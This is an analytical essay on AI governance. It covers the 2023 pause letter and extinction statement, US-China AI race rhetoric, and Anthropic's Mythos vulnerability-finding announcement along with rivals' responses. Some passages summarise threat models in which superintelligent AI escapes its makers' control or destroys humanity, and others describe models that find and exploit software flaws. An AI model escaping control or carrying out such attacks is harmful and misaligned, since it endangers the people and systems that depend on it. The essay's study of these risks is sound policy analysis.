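Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was not realistic, and said he had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were. That is a respectable reason to sign, but if one of the best-known signatories did not expect a pause, it is hard to see why Google would have expected its rivals to observe one.

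### One sentence from the heads of the companies

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

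The statement contained no request to slow down and no mention of a race. This probably explains why, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, people who had stayed away from the first letter were willing to sign the second. A company head could agree with all of it and change nothing at work, so the statement was not a credible signal of willingness to slow down.

The statement's organisers wanted instead to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), notes that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about these risks and presents the statement as a way to overcome this. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

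The statement of 30 May was an attempt to create common knowledge. A researcher who privately feared extinction from AI, and suspected that many colleagues did too, could still keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. After the statement was published, she could point to a list of signatories. The risk of ridicule was real, since two months earlier people in the White House briefing room had laughed when a reporter read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die".

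### What governments did, and why

At the same briefing on 30 March, the reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the pause letter's signatories wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered that a "comprehensive process" was already under way, according to the White House transcript (2023). She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October.

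Her statement had a factual basis. The government's standards agency had issued a framework in January for managing AI risks. AIP reported that on the day of the briefing the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, announced a resource centre based on the framework.

President Biden also saw ChatGPT in use in the Oval Office. Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, describes an aide using it in early April to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song, which impressed Biden. An account in Wired, excerpted in the newsletter Ben's Bites, dates Prabhakar's demonstration to March and attributes the administration's later order to ChatGPT having "stunned the world". If the March date is right, Biden may have seen ChatGPT before the letter came out.

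On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies to Manage AI Risks* (2023) lists security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and investment in cybersecurity. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, note that the commitments focus on models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". This resembles the letter's GPT-4 threshold, but the companies promised to test such models, not to stop training them. The threshold could also have come from the companies, whose chief executives had met Vice President Kamala Harris in May.

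Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety tests, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. These requirements are fairly close to the pause letter's request for "oversight and tracking" of both capable systems and large pools of computing power. But other people had the same idea, including Altman, who told the Senate in May that he wanted an agency to license powerful models. Former President Obama helped to draft the order, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), and the law firm Akin Gump reported in July that the administration was preparing it.

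The letters probably made this work somewhat more urgent and may have drawn more of it towards the most capable models. Without them, the United States would very likely still have issued some kind of order, because ChatGPT had made AI impossible for politicians to ignore. Whatever the letters contributed was short-lived, as President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman returned to the Senate that May for a hearing about beating China and warned that badly considered rules could leave American AI "slowed down".

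There is written evidence that the pause letter had some influence in Europe. A group of Members of the European Parliament replied to it in April 2023, rejecting its "more alarmist statements" but agreeing with its "core message" that AI needed political action, according to China Daily (2023). Their letter (Members of the European Parliament, 2023) promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as part of the EU's AI Act. It also asked President Biden and the European Commission's president to convene a global summit. The Act had already been in preparation for nearly two years, and EU governments had added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022. The pause letter may therefore have strengthened these rules, which have outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not originate them.

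The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, and hosted it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and 26 other countries, together with the EU, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in a speech the week before the summit, which is the best evidence that the statement reached a head of government and was useful to him. But his government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce in April, and on 24 May, before the statement appeared, he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, three of its most important signatories, who could have persuaded him in private.

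### Whether opinion moved

The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. That poll came before the statement, so it cannot measure the statement's effect. The Pew Research Center's surveys are more useful because they repeated the same question. They found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. Opinion clearly moved, but in those eight months millions of people also tried ChatGPT and newspapers wrote about it constantly, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the letters.

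Some critics expected the attention to do harm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in March 2023 that the pause letter "further fuels AI hype" and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. Investment rose sharply afterwards, but investors could look at ChatGPT's sales, and the letter was unlikely to have been their main source of information.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said in April 2023 that the pause letter's aim was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". The letter did reasonably well by that standard, but the institute later changed what it asked for. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, and it replaces the six-month pause with a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence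 can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. These conditions answer Altman's question about what happens when the time runs out, but the statement still does not specify who would check that everyone had stopped.

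## Telling the world that the United States and China are racing

One objection to the AI pause proposed in 2023 was that foreign adversaries would keep going. In Washington, "foreign adversaries" usually means China. Writers and officials have claimed since at least 2017 that the two countries are racing to build AI, and governments can act on that claim with money, laws and export controls.

The claim is also vague, because the race might be to sell AI products around the world, to equip armies with them, or to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. People often cite evidence of one of these races as proof of another.

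### The White House reports and China's plan of 2017

In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI, covering its future, government research and the economic effects of automation. Among many other things, they showed that Chinese researchers had overtaken Americans in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. The World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016) took its headline from this finding.

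In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. Ding (2018) calculates in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the plan's first output target, for 2020, required the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

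The plan resembled the American reports so closely that Allen and Elsa Kania called their article about it *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Kania, who had helped translate the plan, told the New York Times that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy (*As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*). In a 2017 book that Ding translates, Chinese scholars from the technology company Tencent and a government research institute also wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy.

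Chinese officials already knew that American companies led the field, but the reports seem to have changed what they believed about the American government. Kania said that they read the reports as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, according to the Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). Washington launched no such strategy. The Trump administration's budget for 2018 proposed cutting science and technology research by 15%, and its executive order on AI, in February 2019, came with no new money. If Kania is right, China sped up partly to match an American government effort that did not exist.

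China would very likely have produced a national AI plan anyway. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the ancient Chinese game of Go. Two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called this a "Sputnik moment". Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose sharply after the first American report that October, but they rose most that year after AlphaGo's victory.

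Chinese ministries had also begun planning before the White House reports came out. The Wilson Center (2017) describes a robotics plan from April 2016, and a separate three-year plan for AI began the same year. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, present the 2017 national plan as a legacy of central planning. Ding warns against assuming that Chinese officials interpret events as Americans would. The White House reports probably affected the timing and content of the national plan more than whether China had one.

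The Chinese plan, which borrowed from American documents, then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to the plan's publication. Within months, in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

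### A call for a new Manhattan Project

By 2024 senior American officials already knew that China was a competitor. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned about Chinese AI in 2021. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. A Wired report cited by Transformer links those controls to several people who had worked together at a Washington think tank and in the White House. Their influence came more from expertise and government jobs than from publicity.

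In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay in which he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. He called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power stations before China did. He also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies it had not yet done so. Anyone in Beijing could read the essay, so it carried what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

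That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its 32 recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for a race to superintelligence.

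Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners, but they could also have found the idea elsewhere. Altman had argued in the Washington Post in July that democracies must lead in AI, and in October Dario Amodei had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority."

The recommendation had little visible effect on policy over the next few months. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed American military or industrial policy. Two of the commissioners were still explaining the proposal to Axios in February 2025. That summer, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum opposed such a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and thought it had not begun.

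Aschenbrenner's essay may have had more influence on investors. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund, which Transformer reports now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That is very little compared with the hundreds of billions that American companies spend on data centres, and buying shares from other investors doesn't pay for new ones.

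### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download and test it, so it was much better evidence of Chinese progress than an essay. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17% in a day as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips.

American officials had been restricting chip exports for more than two years because they took Chinese developers seriously. R1 gave them a better idea of how far those developers had got, but many used it to defend policies they already favoured. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been his reason.

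According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several other analysts thought that R1 strengthened the case for export controls and other measures to hold China back, and did not oblige the United States to speed up. Both responses assume a race, but speeding up mainly affects American safety rules, while holding China back mainly affects Chinese hardware. A government could respond in either way to news that a rival is close.

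R1 also did not show that the two countries were level. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. The essay accepts that there is a race, but argues that a lead of this size leaves room for safety rules.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the next few years. In it, an American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and fear of losing makes it harder for the Americans to slow down. In one ending they slow down, and the results are mostly good. In the other they race, and superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

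Kokotajlo had thought about whether publishing this would encourage a race. In an interview that summer, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said that the worry kept him up at night "a bit". He expected AI companies to quote the scenario to investors, and to justify cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or to a less careful competitor. He published it anyway, for two reasons:

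- The companies were looking for excuses to do what they already wanted to do. Without "AI 2027" they would have found another excuse, so he doubted that it made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour.
- The public needed to know where AI was heading. If people could see the dangers, they might steer away from them.

He compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver accelerates.

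The first reason applies the redundancy argument only to companies, where it is fairly strong. Kokotajlo said that many people at AI companies already expected something like his scenario but were too busy building it to write about it. The argument is weaker for investors, some of whom may have been hearing the idea for the first time. His bus analogy also leaves out the other buses. American voters might persuade their government to slow down, but they have no vote in China.

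According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read "AI 2027", including Vice President JD Vance. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 about pausing AI, Vance wondered whether China would pause as well, or whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Vance had seen China as a rival for years, so if he learned anything from the scenario, it was probably that AI might escape human control. He was willing to consider a pause, which a campaigner could count as progress, but he doubted it because of the race.

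One podcast guest accused "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness" of helping to bring about the race they describe (Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*). Kokotajlo's team, which wrote "AI 2027", has since published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to a verified deal and delay superintelligence until 2040. The new scenario gives readers who believe "AI 2027" a detailed alternative to racing.

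### Winning the race as official policy

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It promises to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state laws on AI, and get government departments, especially the military, to use more AI.

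The plan obviously contained no news for the people who wrote it, and the companies had already been making the same argument to them. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and used the competition to support all its proposals, including a looser approach to copyright for the material it trains its models on.

It is hard to say how much talk of a race contributed to deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American leaders present AI as a contest for national survival and then drop rules that might slow it down. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. But Cruz and the administration disliked regulation in general, so they would probably have opposed many of the same rules without a Chinese competitor.

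The effect may be larger on people who have not made up their minds. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, though he gave other reasons, including that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

There is a little evidence that the Action Plan affected the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese officials already knew that Washington wanted to lead in AI, but an official declaration gave opponents of guardrails something to quote and made anyone who proposed restraint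 look naive. One remark at one meeting can't show how often this happened.

The administration did not behave as if it were in an all-out race to AGI. It let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant most of the world using American technology.

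Selling chips to China makes sense in that contest but would be reckless in a race to superintelligence. Public statements hardly distinguish between the two. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, can be heard saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". A listener in Beijing would struggle to tell which race he meant.

### Whether Beijing is racing towards AGI

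Chinese government documents give little support to the idea of a state race to AGI. Transformer examined the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's national strategy, and found no mention of AGI or superintelligence. The initiative mainly aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the government to any particular approach.

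Translation causes some of the confusion. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something useful in many industries but not necessarily a machine that surpasses people. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a government-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner,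 both think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

Other evidence points towards competition. In 2018 Xi Jinping ordered officials to seize "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that the Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment and that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. By October 2025 people in China had started to talk about superintelligence, according to NBC News. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary called the arms-race framing "both wrong and counterproductive", but it accepted that China was aggressively pursuing military AI.

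A government could also hide its real aims, and the Soviet Union and the United States each misjudged the other's plans during the missile race. But a secret AGI project on the American model would need an enormous number of chips in a few places. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool its computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests watching data centres' energy use and chip smuggling for signs that this is changing.

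China is clearly competing hard in AI. The public evidence so far suggests that it is trying to use the technology widely and depend less on foreign suppliers, and that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

### Whether the story can create the race

Some researchers fear that talk of an AI race could eventually cause one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated such talk as a danger separate from an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for researchers and China had just announced its ambitions. They recommended looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

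Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls this story a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling. The Transformer article reaches a similar view, but its author co-wrote the paper it is based on with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two views are not independent.

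The claim that China is racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. American officials say that China is racing and use this to justify building faster. Chinese officials see the building, hear the speeches and conclude that the United States will never hold back. They start racing too, and American officials cite this as proof that they were right.

Announcing a race can change what China does only if China's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do, as in a trust dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a speech that lowered China's confidence in American restraint from 70% to 60% would be enough to start a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech would make no difference.

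*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that under these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

1. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A country can race without much risk of this only if its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or thinks that it might win.
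2. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest.
3. The people in charge of such a system would have enormous power at home. An American government that raced to protect democracy might end up destroying it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint, and they want inspections so that each could check that the other was holding back.

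Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is more hopeful than the facts justify. A government might still prefer to race alone if it trusted its own scientists to control the AI and thought it could finish before anyone attacked. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful because the most advanced developers are companies that sell their models to the public and may use the same data centres to train the next ones.

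If publicity helped both governments understand the dangers of superintelligence, they would have good reason to cooperate. But it could also give a government that had never thought about superintelligence a reason to race for it, or to bomb another country's data centres. An essay that stresses the military advantage and leaves out the dangers gives its readers only the case for racing.

The best evidence that talk of a race can affect it comes from 2016 and 2017, when Chinese officials apparently responded to an American strategy that was never launched. There is much less evidence of such an effect with AGI. "Situational Awareness", the Manhattan Project proposal and the Action Plan had all been public for months when China published its cautious five-year plan in March 2026. Chinese leaders may still be deciding how to respond, or may have plans they haven't announced, but talk of a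 race does not yet seem to have made China race to build AGI.

Other analysts think the danger is underestimating the competition. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls the contest the defining technological rivalry of a generation and compares its urgency to that of the nuclear arms race. If that is right, a government that played down the contest would leave its citizens unable to judge export controls, military spending or a treaty. Kokotajlo makes a related argument, but he wants people to know about the race so that they can stop it.

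Most critics of race rhetoric, however, do not ask people to stop discussing Chinese AI. Carnegie's commentary argued that the United States should be realistic about Chinese military AI while cooperating with China. Commentators can report that China is investing heavily in AI without adding that it is racing to build a superintelligence and take over the world. The first claim is well supported, and much of the harm Ó hÉigeartaigh fears comes from the second.

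### Experiments on how people react

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several race messages in a 2019 study of American attitudes, which they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They surveyed 2,000 people and divided them at random into four groups. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others also read a short news article:

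- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The shared-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

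On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Only the arms-race article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for investment, and none of the three articles changed support for cooperation much.

These results are somewhat reassuring for people who want to warn about a race. A warning about war made Americans less keen on military AI, and an appeal to beat China didn't make them keener. But the shared-humanity article also warned of war and had no clear effect. Perhaps readers paid more attention to Musk than to Hawking, or Hawking's hopeful words weakened the warning. Luck could also have played a part, since three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect.

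The experiment cannot show what happens when people first hear about a race, because even the comparison group had just read a sentence saying that one was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little effect because that sentence had already influenced participants. Testing this would require another group who read nothing about a race.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. About 46% rated American research as above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of Chinese research. By most measures the United States was ahead, so many Americans overestimated China's relative position before anyone showed them an article. Accurate reporting might have made them less worried about losing.

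A much smaller pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, tested a more frightening message. Forty-two people from a Telegram group for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself, China was about to hand it control of the military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

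| Event in the next 100 years | No crisis story | After the crisis story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

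The crisis story raised every estimate, and a combined test gave p = 0.040. But with about 20 people in each group, a few optimists could have produced the whole difference. Readers of a forum about AI risk are also unlike most voters, and even among them, 38% of those who read the story authorised the strike.

The public in both countries may be more open to restraint than the race story suggests. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people compared sets of AI rules. In every country they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and across the whole sample they favoured international rules over national ones. However, the survey measured people's views on regulation in general, and they might answer differently if a politician who opposed such rules told them that the other country was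 about to win.

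## Anthropic's Mythos warning of April 2026, and how rivals read warnings

American officials learned little new about Chinese models from most public talk of a race with China. By contrast, Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that it had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic presented this as a warning to everyone who runs important software, but competitors also learned from it how far Anthropic had got.

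### What Anthropic announced, and what defenders did

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to crash or take control of a system. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

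Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors in building frontier models, was therefore in the programme from the start, but OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

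Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash instead, a short code that doesn't reveal the details but lets people confirm later that Anthropic had them in April.

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

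Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged about 6,200 flaws in this software as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows for a fix, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them more slowly.

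Much of this work did not depend on publicity. Many partners had been using the model privately for several weeks before 7 April, and Anthropic could have kept adding partners without a public announcement. The announcement reached organisations outside the programme, and Anthropic wrote in May that Glasswing had prompted many of them to check their own code with models already on sale, though it gave no figure. In June it invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

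### The charge that the warning was marketing

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" in an interview that he and Greg Brockman gave to the technology podcast Core Memory, titled *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. The remark appears in Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), an economic model of how competitors interpret warnings. (This Ding, at Renmin University of China, is not the Ding who wrote about China's AI plan in 2018.) Gizmodo reported that an OpenAI executive made a similar attack in an internal memo that leaked the same month, calling Anthropic a company built on "fear, restriction" and the rule of a small group.

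OpenAI had its own reasons to play the announcement down. In the same week, it sent some investors a note claiming an advantage over Anthropic in computing power, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). It had also issued a similar warning about its own products, so if such warnings are advertising, OpenAI had advertised too. In December 2025 it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the second-highest level of cyber risk on its scale (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

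Bruce Schneier, a security expert who does not run a rival AI company, was also unimpressed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Schneier had a point about finding flaws. The day after the announcement, researchers at the security company AISLE reported that widely available models could already find some of the same flaws. The evidence for Mythos was stronger for carrying out an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a little later, completed it in 2 of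 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to show which of the two models is better, but the results support Anthropic's claim that something had changed.

An accurate warning can also promote the company that issues it. In its announcement, Anthropic claimed that Mythos had the highest scores of any model on various programming tests, which defenders did not need to know to patch their software. Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader in Beijing might reasonably have taken that as a reason to speed up China's own AI development.

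### Whether OpenAI sped up

OpenAI acted within a week. On 14 April it extended a restricted programme for security work to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The most trusted of them could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary version. On 7 May OpenAI offered a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group. By late June an updated version had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

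Most of OpenAI's work began before Anthropic's warning, so those dates don't show that the warning provoked OpenAI into catching up in eleven weeks. OpenAI had opened the restricted programme in February and committed $10 million of free use to security teams, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber*. It wrote in April that its safeguards had taken "many months" to develop. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a restricted security product and had a separate new model on the way.

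That new model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, judging by the dates in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Two weeks is too short to plan, train and test a frontier model. The warning could have affected the timing of OpenAI's announcements, or the effort it put into the June update, but the record does not show that it changed OpenAI's schedule. A clear example would have been useful to Ding, who nevertheless reaches the same conclusion.

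OpenAI's April expansion is also a poor example of pursuit, because it gave defenders more access to a version of an existing model. Ding recommends distinguishing this kind of response from a decision to build more powerful models sooner. In practice the two overlap, because a company that earns the trust of banks and software makers also gains customers.

Governments may have reacted more than OpenAI did. By early May the White House was discussing executive actions on how companies release new models. By late June Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI released its updated cyber model so freely that Axios found it puzzling. If the warning helped bring about those controls, Anthropic suffered for it in a way that no rival did, and other companies will remember that when they find something dangerous.

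### A rumour that OpenAI did act on

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's account of a mathematical result from September 2026, shows how quickly the company can respond to news of a competitor. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. The company says it began an effort that same day to test a new internal model on all the problems that were still open.

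One of these concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first AI agents, the agents proved that it could.

The rumour was partly wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. OpenAI believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and did not learn otherwise until it had finished its own proof. Like the Americans who raced Germany to build an atomic bomb, OpenAI was competing partly against progress its rival had not made.

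Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated the dispute as a test of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

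OpenAI says that it acted on the rumour, but it also cites a sharp improvement in the new model, which it had been training since 28 August. It would almost certainly have tried such a model on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only days or weeks. OpenAI later moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes because its own agents had solved a version of the Euler problem.

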